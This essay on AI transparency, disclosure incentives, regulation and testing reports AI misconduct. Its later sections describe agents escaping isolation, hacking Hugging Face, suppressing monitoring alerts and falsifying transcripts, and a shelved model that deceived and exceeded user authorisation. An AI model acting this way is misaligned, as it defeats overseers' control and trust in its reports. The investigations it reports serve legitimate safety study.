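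These examples come largely from her own work, and rearrest may be so hard to predict that no model does it well. But they still show that the trade-off isn't inevitable.

The argument has limited application to language models. It predates today's models and is strongest for data with a modest number of meaningful inputs. A model drafting a discharge letter starts from pages of free text, and nobody has written a short list of rules that could do the same job. Rudin thinks designers can make image recognition partly interpretable without losing accuracy, so unstructured data does not rule the approach out. But a language model can write almost anything, rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers as an image classifier does.

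Rudin's argument does apply where someone uses a language model for a task that needs only tabular data. A bank that asked one to estimate an applicant's risk from income and debts might do just as well with a few rules. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That would give the bank an easy way to find out whether the language model was worth using.

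COMPAS is not very complicated, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if its owner published the formula, which is a trade secret. In this case, transparency would reduce the owner's profit rather than the model's accuracy.

### The cost of readable reasoning

A readable chain of thought is the closest that commercial language models come to an interpretable design. To keep it readable, developers have to avoid rewarding chains of thought for looking acceptable, and they may have to forgo reportedly more efficient designs, such as the looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra.

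Each use of the model can also cost more. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor, but needed more computation overall. Suppose that drafting 1,000 discharge letters costs a hospital £20 with the larger model and £30 with the smaller one. The difference is a penny a letter, about the cost of a second of a pharmacist's time, so the hospital might be happy to pay it. A company that answers billions of questions for free would be less willing to spend an extra penny on each.

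OpenAI released Astra although its own tests had found it substantially less monitorable than its predecessor. OpenAI evidently judged that the model's advantages justified this loss. The loss may be small for ordinary errors, because a chain of thought often leaves out their cause.

### Hidden reasoning and copying

A developer can keep a model's reasoning readable and still hide it from customers. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. It cited competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor the reasoning.

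The competitive worry is distillation, in which a rival puts many questions to a model and trains its own model on the output. If that output includes a chain of thought, the rival's model can imitate the method as well as the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated the technique in 2025 by training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its own reasoning model, R1. The smaller models became much better at mathematics.

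This is a good reason not to publish raw reasoning, but a weaker reason to withhold it from everyone. A supplier could show it to a regulator, or to a hospital investigating a wrong dose, under a confidentiality agreement.

Suppliers also guard their training data. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers of generative AI to reveal what data they used. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that the law is a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A rival that knew which data had proved most useful could save a lot of money.

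Another argument for secrecy is that people will game a model once they know how it works. Rudin replies that this mostly happens to badly designed models. A credit model, for example, should let people raise their scores only by becoming better borrowers. This reply works for credit but not for war, because an enemy can fool a model by putting heaters in decoys without becoming any less dangerous.

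Unlike these secrets, failure rates would not help a rival build a better model. If a rival learned that a supplier's model invents a dose in 30% of letters when the medication list is missing, it could use that figure to win customers, but not to improve its own model. Trade secrecy can therefore explain why suppliers hide reasoning and training data, but any that hide failure rates probably have other reasons.

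### Lawsuits and lost sales

One such reason is that plaintiffs can quote a supplier's admissions. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites two of OpenAI's publications against it. OpenAI reported in one that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and in the other that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Lawyers at other AI companies might well respond to the case by advising them to publish less.

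Withholding information also carries legal risks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, and his office says the company has not answered its detailed questions about similar incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state describes OpenAI's response to its subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to a CyberScoop passage reproduced in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Florida's suit alleges that ChatGPT is prone to dangerous errors and that OpenAI has actively downplayed them, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit*. OpenAI responds that its efforts to address the problem have been extensive and transparent,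 and that California is singling it out for something every major laboratory has found. As of mid-November, no court had tested California's allegations.

Liability based on what a supplier knew could discourage suppliers from measuring how often their systems fail. A supplier that publishes its failure rate gives plaintiffs evidence, and one that hides the rate may have to hand it over under subpoena. A supplier that never measured the rate avoids both problems, unless a court decides that failing to test was itself negligent.

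Liability for the harm itself should have the opposite effect. Rudin complains that companies that profit from black boxes often face no consequences when the models make mistakes. A prisoner may serve too long a sentence because of a typing error in a risk score, while the company that designed the score loses nothing. If the company had to pay for the error whether or not it knew about the weakness, it would have good reason to look for weaknesses and remove them.

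The effect of publishing error rates on a supplier's sales depends on how buyers view suppliers that publish none. A hospital might choose a supplier that publishes nothing over one that reports errors in 3% of letters, because it has seen no bad news about the first. A more suspicious hospital would ask why the first supplier had no figure to show.

### When buyers should suspect silence

If all buyers were suspicious, suppliers might disclose their failure rates even if no law required it. Suppose three suppliers have failure rates of 1%, 5% and 9%. Buyers know these three figures but not which supplier has which, so they assume that a supplier that doesn't disclose its rate has the average one.

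| Suppliers still silent | Rate buyers assume for a silent supplier | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5% and 9% | 5% | The 1% supplier |
| 5% and 9% | 7% | The 5% supplier |
| 9% | 9% | Nobody |

The best supplier discloses because buyers would otherwise assume it was average. Buyers then think less of the suppliers that stay silent, so the second supplier discloses too. Only the worst supplier is still silent, so buyers infer its figure of 9%, and it gains nothing by withholding it. Economists call this process unravelling.

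Disclosure stops working if buyers cannot verify the error rates, because the worst supplier can also announce a rate of 1%. Sensible buyers would then ignore every announcement and assume 5% for everyone, and the best supplier would gain nothing from being honest. The worst supplier might not even have to lie, because an error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error, as Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes. A supplier could greatly improve its figures by choosing a lenient standard.

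Unravelling may also stop partway if disclosure is costly. Suppose disclosure costs a supplier, in legal risk and staff time, as much as it would gain from lowering buyers' estimate by 3 percentage points. The best supplier still discloses, because doing so lowers its estimate by 4 points, from 5% to 1%. The second-best would lower its estimate by only 2 points, from 7% to 5%, so it stays silent, and buyers cannot tell it from the worst. If the cost were worth more than 4 points, even the best supplier would stay silent.

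The last difficulty is that a silent supplier may not have measured its failure rate. Suppose buyers think there is an even chance that any given supplier has done so. The two better suppliers disclose if they have a figure, but half the time they don't have one. The worst stays silent either way. The average rate for a silent supplier is then

(½ × 1% + ½ × 5% + 1 × 9%) ÷ 2 = 6%

The worst supplier looks 3 points better than it is, because it could be a good supplier that has never run the test.

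All three difficulties affect language models, and the last may be the most serious. A general-purpose model has a different failure rate for each use. A supplier that has never seen a hospital's records can't know how often its model invents doses in that hospital's letters, so the hospital can infer little from the supplier's silence. Hospitals could infer more if they agreed on a test and asked every supplier to run it, or let someone else run it, on the same records.

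### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers fall far short of the near-complete openness that nearly all of them would show if unravelling worked well. This third and latest edition of the index scores developers on 100 items of information, such as the sources of their training data, the computing power they used and the risks they tested for. The average score of 13 companies was 40.7 out of 100, compared with 58 for the companies in the 2024 edition and 37 in 2023.

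| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each.

The fall since 2024 is not based on directly comparable scores, because the researchers changed many of the items and added new companies. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. However, adding companies cannot explain why Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Some companies had stopped publishing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

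Developers tend to publish test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No developer adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests. A model trained on the test questions will probably do better on them than on new ones, so its published failure rate may be too low, which is the verification problem from the example above.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest American developers score in the middle because they want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. The three companies at the top sell mainly to other businesses. This fits the idea that suspicious buyers lead sellers to disclose more, since a bank can demand documents before it signs a contract, while someone downloading a chatbot rarely asks for any. With only 13 companies, however, this is weak evidence. The index also measures openness,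 not quality, so a developer could score well while selling an unreliable model.

### What the law requires

Legislatures can require companies to disclose information that buyers don't obtain themselves. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explain what information providers must disclose and to whom. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises its requirements.

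| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| The public receives | A summary of the training content | A transparency report and, from the larger developers, a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
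| Businesses that build on the model receive | Information on its capabilities and limits | What the public receives |
| Authorities receive | Technical documentation and, for systemic-risk models, reports of serious incidents | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in danger) and, from the larger developers, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

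Neither law clearly obliges a developer to publish how often its model gets ordinary tasks wrong. The European duty to inform businesses about a model's limits comes closest. It could let a hospital's software company learn that a model is unreliable on drug doses, but the developer might try to comply with a vague sentence about inaccurate medical information. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes, and an invented dose of bisoprolol would not count as one, even if the same model invented doses in hundreds of hospitals.

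The Commission first used its new powers within a month, sending formal requests for information to two groups of developers in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data had to provide one and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission asked others, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models in use. Its AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on these models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, so these businesses can now complain if they cannot get the information they are owed.

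OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about hacking incidents involving their models before the public heard of them, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers such incidents. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A request for information does not establish that anyone broke the law, and there were no reports of fines under these rules by early December.

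The Commission can do little with the answers unless it can check them. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups warn that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The Commission is building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

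California has the same problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the state's SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose their evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report's recommendations include strengthening California's capacity for evaluation, so the state's ability to verify companies' evidence still lags behind its reliance on them.

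SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta's suit instead relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company that already does such monitoring, or expects to have to, is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals must do it too. For the same reason, a supplier could support compulsory publication of failure rates even if it would never publish its own first.

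### A model that OpenAI did not release

Developers sometimes accept a commercial cost without being legally ordered to. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

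These faults came partly from an improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had become less "lazy" about hard tasks, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between persistence and staying within limits. If a bank asks an agent to reconcile two sets of accounts and one file is locked, a persistent agent may look for another way into the file where a lazy one would give up. The bank would want this only if the agent had permission.

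Shelving the model hurt OpenAI commercially. The model was better than earlier ones at completing demanding work without help. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, and it competes with Anthropic for developers' business (Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing the Wall Street Journal). However, OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It was also facing an investigation by California's attorney general. Releasing a model it knew to be more deceptive might have hurt the company more than shelving it did.

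The case is better evidence about safety than about disclosure, because a developer loses no customers by admitting the faults of a model it is not selling. OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor is stronger evidence about disclosure, because OpenAI was about to sell that model. Neither admission included a failure rate that a hospital or bank could use for its own work.

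### Whether trustworthy AI pays

Some people argue that transparency and commercial performance do not conflict in the long run because trustworthy AI is more profitable. An opinion article in IPS Journal points out that AI companies need far more customers to justify their valuations, and that public distrust could bring harsher regulation or end the use of a technology altogether, as with German nuclear power. The industry as a whole therefore has a strong interest in being trusted, but any one company's interest is weaker. If it publishes its failures, it bears the whole cost in lawsuits and lost sales, while its rivals share any improvement in public opinion of AI.

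In 2026, Deloitte's *Banking on trust* surveyed 24 leaders of large banks and 111 senior staff in technology, AI and data. It scored the banks on an index of AI governance, which covers policies, organisation, controls, training and monitoring. A score 10 points higher was associated with an "average revenue growth uplift" of 10%. It is unclear whether this means 10% or 10 percentage points, so for a bank whose revenue was growing by 5% a year, the uplift could mean growth of 5.5% or 15%.

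Deloitte presents the 10% as the uplift "from" better governance, but elsewhere it describes the two as "linked" or "associated". The growth may have paid for the governance, or well-managed banks may be good at both. The same explanations could apply to SAS's finding that firms with trustworthy AI practices report better returns. Deloitte sells advice on governing AI, so, like SAS, it has a commercial interest in the result.

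Even if good governance raises a bank's revenue, that would not show that disclosure does too. A bank can train its staff, monitor its models and score well on a governance index without telling customers how often its chatbot quotes the wrong fee.

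## Whether trust can be justified without explanation

A hospital may have good reason to trust a model even if its supplier discloses little about it. People trust many things they can't explain, including most drugs, because someone has tested them and someone will be held responsible if they cause harm. If testing and accountability are also enough to justify trust in a language model, explaining its failures matters less than advocates of explanation assume.

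### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments whose workings nobody fully understands, and that it is right to do so. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People expect experts to explain their advice because in some fields experts can. A structural engineer knows which forces act on a bridge and can calculate whether it will stand.
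2. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood.
3. Where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful trials are a better guide to what works than theories are.
4. Opaque AI resembles much of medicine in this respect, including the judgement of experienced doctors, who often cannot say how they weighed a patient's age against her other illnesses.
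5. A hospital should therefore prefer the system that trials have shown to be most accurate at a task, whether or not anyone can explain it.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more illness. His best evidence supports his claim that trials are a better guide than theories. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. About half the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail, although most had a plausible theory behind them.

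The argument supports only limited uses of AI. London would restrict each system to the tasks for which trials have validated it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. A model that only drafts discharge letters could qualify, but a chatbot that answers any medical question could not, because nobody can run a trial for every question.

One of London's own examples shows what trials can miss. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted risk under usual care and was wrong only as a guide to who needed care, so the remedy is to validate a system for its actual use. This is fair, but someone has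 to notice that the two uses differ. A test on old records would have confirmed the network's predictions. Reading the model would have been quicker and safer than a trial that used the network to decide who got intensive care, which would have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after some asthmatic patients had gone without that care.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot describe the process. Someone who reads the time from a good clock need not know how clocks work. Under "computational reliabilism", a doctor is likewise justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time. Four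 kinds of evidence can show that it does:

- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model
- its record of success and failure in earlier uses
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation alone cannot justify trust. Developers often explain an opaque algorithm with a second program, such as one that produces a heatmap. The doctor then needs a reason to trust the second program, and if that reason is another explanation, it needs justifying too. This is a strong objection to post hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME. It is weaker against an experiment like deleting the medication list from copies of a patient's record, because that involves no second opaque program and anyone with the records can repeat it.

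"Most of the time" is a low standard for drug doses. Durán and Jongsma (2021) explain in *Response to our reviewers* that the theory allows for degrees of trust and that others may add indicators or rank them. This makes the theory more plausible, but it does not establish how much evidence a hospital needs. Schuster and Boge likewise worry that, for testing in general, it is unclear when the evidence is sufficient and diverse enough.

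A high test score does not always justify trust in a model. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored about 95% on a set of more than 1,850 identity photographs. Durán argues that this score does not justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their facial features. He therefore counts sound scientific practice and scrutiny by a research community as evidence of reliability, alongside technical performance. His example suggests that people need some theory to decide which test results to believe, although London emphasises how often theories mislead.

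Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor may be justified in trusting a result without being justified in acting on it. If a reliable system predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, two doctors may both believe the prediction, yet one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that facts and values are often harder to separate. A system that recommends chemotherapy may have a built-in judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. If nobody can inspect the system, the patient may never learn that she disagrees with that judgement, and a trial that measured only survival would not reveal this either.

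### Why a model is not like aspirin

Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works in the same way from one year to the next, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. A trial of last year's model may therefore be weak evidence of how this year's performs. A hospital could keep the version it tested, if its contract allows, but it would then have to go without improvements or pay for a new trial each time it accepted one.

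A system can become less accurate even if its version stays the same, because the world changes. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that diagnoses the severity of cancer and has learned that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have more serious forms. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system may go on rating these patients' tumours as more dangerous than they are. Some patients have unnecessary surgery, and the error is hard to spot because nobody can easily tell whether a tumour would have caused harm once it has been removed. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the mistake, so they agree with London about the value of trials. However, a trial from before the closure would not reveal it.

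An old trial of an antibiotic may also overstate how well the drug works today, because bacteria evolve resistance. But doctors know why this happens and test for resistance. A hospital that did not know its cancer system relied on patients' addresses would have no reason to repeat the trial when a factory closed.

### How many clean tests are enough

If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. A system with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing every trial. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 50 operations can rule out a death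 rate above about 6%, but not one of 4%.

The table applies the rule to discharge letters, assuming that a pharmacist needs five minutes to check each one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Pharmacist's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 300 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% or more | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| One in a million or more | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

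A supplier that claims a failure rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support the claim. A large hospital could run that many trials once, but probably not for every monthly update. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 50 bad letters a year in a hospital that sends 50,000.

A single failure greatly increases the number of trials needed to show that a system's failure rate is below a given limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns AI systems that learn by trial and error, calculates that showing a rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the numbers are about 3,000, 4,700 and 6,300. A supplier that discarded every batch of trials containing a failure and reported only the clean one would be misleading its customers.

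The trials must also be independent and resemble the cases in use. If the hospital runs 300 records through the model ten times each, it gets 3,000 letters. But if the record largely determines whether the model fails, the letters count as only 300 trials, and the limit is 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three conditions for inferring safety in use from a test: there must be enough trials, the test cases must represent those in use, and a pass must reflect a general property of the model, not just learning to pass the test. The 3/*n* rule deals only with the number of trials.

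Kaur also calculates how far a clean test result should change someone's mind. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to produce harmful output in 1% of cases or in 0.5%. If 520 prompts, the number in a well-known test called AdvBench, produce no harmful output, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 43%, so the same test is good evidence about common failures but almost worthless for rare ones.

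More skilful tests can provide more evidence from fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that would make an unsafe model misbehave 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attempt to make a model misbehave would then be as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts are about a harm rate of 0.1%. Kaur works for a security company's research laboratory, which may have an interest in recommending skilled testing, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Testers need a good idea of how the model might fail to design such a procedure, so explanations of failure can greatly reduce the number of trials needed.

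*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, a paper from November 2026, proposes a way to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next case will produce a failure nobody has seen before. Testers can stop once this limit falls below a threshold they chose in advance. The method assumes that every case comes independently from the same source, so the limit would no longer hold if, for example, a hospital opened a new kind of ward.

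### Where explanation earns its place

Explanation is most useful when the mix of cases changes. In the hospital example, the model invented doses in 78 of 2,000 letters, or 3.9%. The rate was 30% for letters without a medication list and 1% for the rest. Suppose a second hospital, where half of the records lack a list, is considering buying the same model. If the hospital knows only the overall rate, it will expect 39 errors in 1,000 letters. If it knows that missing lists cause most of the errors, it will expect about 155, with 150 in letters without a list and 5 in the rest.

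The second hospital could discover this by running its own trial, but with the explanation it could predict it before producing any letters. It should still test the prediction, because its records might differ in other ways. Checking 100 letters would usually be enough to tell a 4% rate from a 15% rate, far fewer than it would need to establish a low rate without a prediction.

Explanation is also valuable where nobody can run enough trials. Armed forces cannot rehearse a war 3,000 times, and the worst failures may be too rare for any practical test to detect. In these cases, an explanation is weaker evidence than a large trial would be, but it may be better than a trial under the wrong conditions. Truong and colleagues call trust an inferior substitute for explanation because someone who merely takes knowledge on trust cannot adapt it to a new situation or pass it on effectively.

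London's argument seems right where trials are affordable, the cases are stable and someone can limit the damage from an error. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, also takes a middle position, finding a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

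### Institutions that let people trust without understanding

Few patients could run a trial or judge an explanation. They trust a drug partly because they expect someone else to have checked it. Four institutions could do this checking for AI.

| Institution | What people check | Who usually pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Whether a company's records and tests support its claims | The audited company | The auditor wants to keep the client |
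| Safety case | Whether the evidence adds up to safety in a stated use | The developer or operator | Its writers want to reach a favourable conclusion |
| Liability with insurance | Who must pay for harm, and how likely it is | The party at fault or its insurer, and customers through prices | Causes are hard to prove and rare disasters hard to price |
| Incident investigation | What went wrong, and why | Governments in aviation; for AI, companies or the investigators | It starts after the harm, and depends on access |

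Illinois's SB 315 covers audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of the auditors. Both 2026 measures are needed, because a required audit offers little assurance if anyone can call themselves an auditor. But registration does not prove competence, and a company that chooses its own auditor may avoid strict ones. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning the auditor and billing the company. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan could still pass a company with a poor plan. A hospital would also need an audit of its own use of AI, because an audit of the developer's safety plans would provide little information about drug doses.

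In a safety case, the developer or operator has to argue that the system is safe. They make a claim about a particular use, divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. A hospital might claim that at most 1 discharge letter in 2,000 reaches a patient's doctor with a wrong dose. It could support this by showing that the model gets the dose wrong in at most 1 letter in 100 and that pharmacists miss at most 1 wrong dose in 20. Testing the whole process would take about 6,000 trials in which no wrong dose reached a doctor. Testing the two parts separately would take about 300 letters in which the model made no dose errors and 60 deliberately planted errors, all of which the pharmacists would have to catch, though the hospital could then be less than 95% confident that both claims hold.

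The lower error rate assumes that pharmacists catch the model's errors as often as they catch others. If they tend to miss the plausible doses that the model tends to invent, the true rate could be close to 1 in 100. A good safety case would state this assumption and test it by planting the kinds of errors the model makes, which requires some knowledge of how it fails. Safety cases can also become a formality. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people responsible for it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

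Liability gives people a different reason to trust a product, because the supplier will lose money if it harms them. Insurance can turn that liability into pressure to prevent errors. Suppose wrong doses lead to five claims a year against a hospital, at an average of £20,000 each. An insurer would have to charge more than £100,000 a year to cover them. If the hospital could halve the claims by paying a pharmacist to complete the medication lists, the insurer could reduce the premium by about £50,000, and neither would need to know how the model works.

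Insurers need a record of past claims, and a new version of a model has none. They also prefer losses that are independent. One driver's crash rarely causes another's, but one faulty update could produce wrong doses in hundreds of hospitals on the same day. An insurer might charge a very high premium for this risk or refuse to cover it. An injured patient may also have to prove that the wrong dose caused the harm and that someone was at fault, so explanation remains important in court even if it played no part in the decision to trust the model.

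### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what an incident investigation can achieve when a company involves outsiders. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models involved were running with reduced safeguards in an internal security test and bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes the reports that OpenAI and outside researchers published on 26 August.

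The outside report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could read more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought.

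OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation, which did not cover earlier incidents during training, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

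The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible because of a mistake. They still tried to get a passing score, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. Some joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. This account identifies conditions that testers can look for, such as impossible tasks and unexpected contact between agents.

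The investigation leaves open what in the models' training made them willing to behave this way. The data did not include all of the agents' messages, and the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also relied partly on chains of thought, which can omit the real cause of an action. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

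METR says it worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator who takes no fee can therefore still depend on a company's goodwill, much as an auditor depends on a client.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers believed better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. METR called for investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.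 This would test a cause in the same way as removing the medication list from a patient's record.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, by law if companies would not agree to it. In November, California sued OpenAI over the incident and cited the company's own publications against it. The lawsuit strengthened the case for a legal duty, because a developer that can choose whether to admit investigators now has more reason to refuse.
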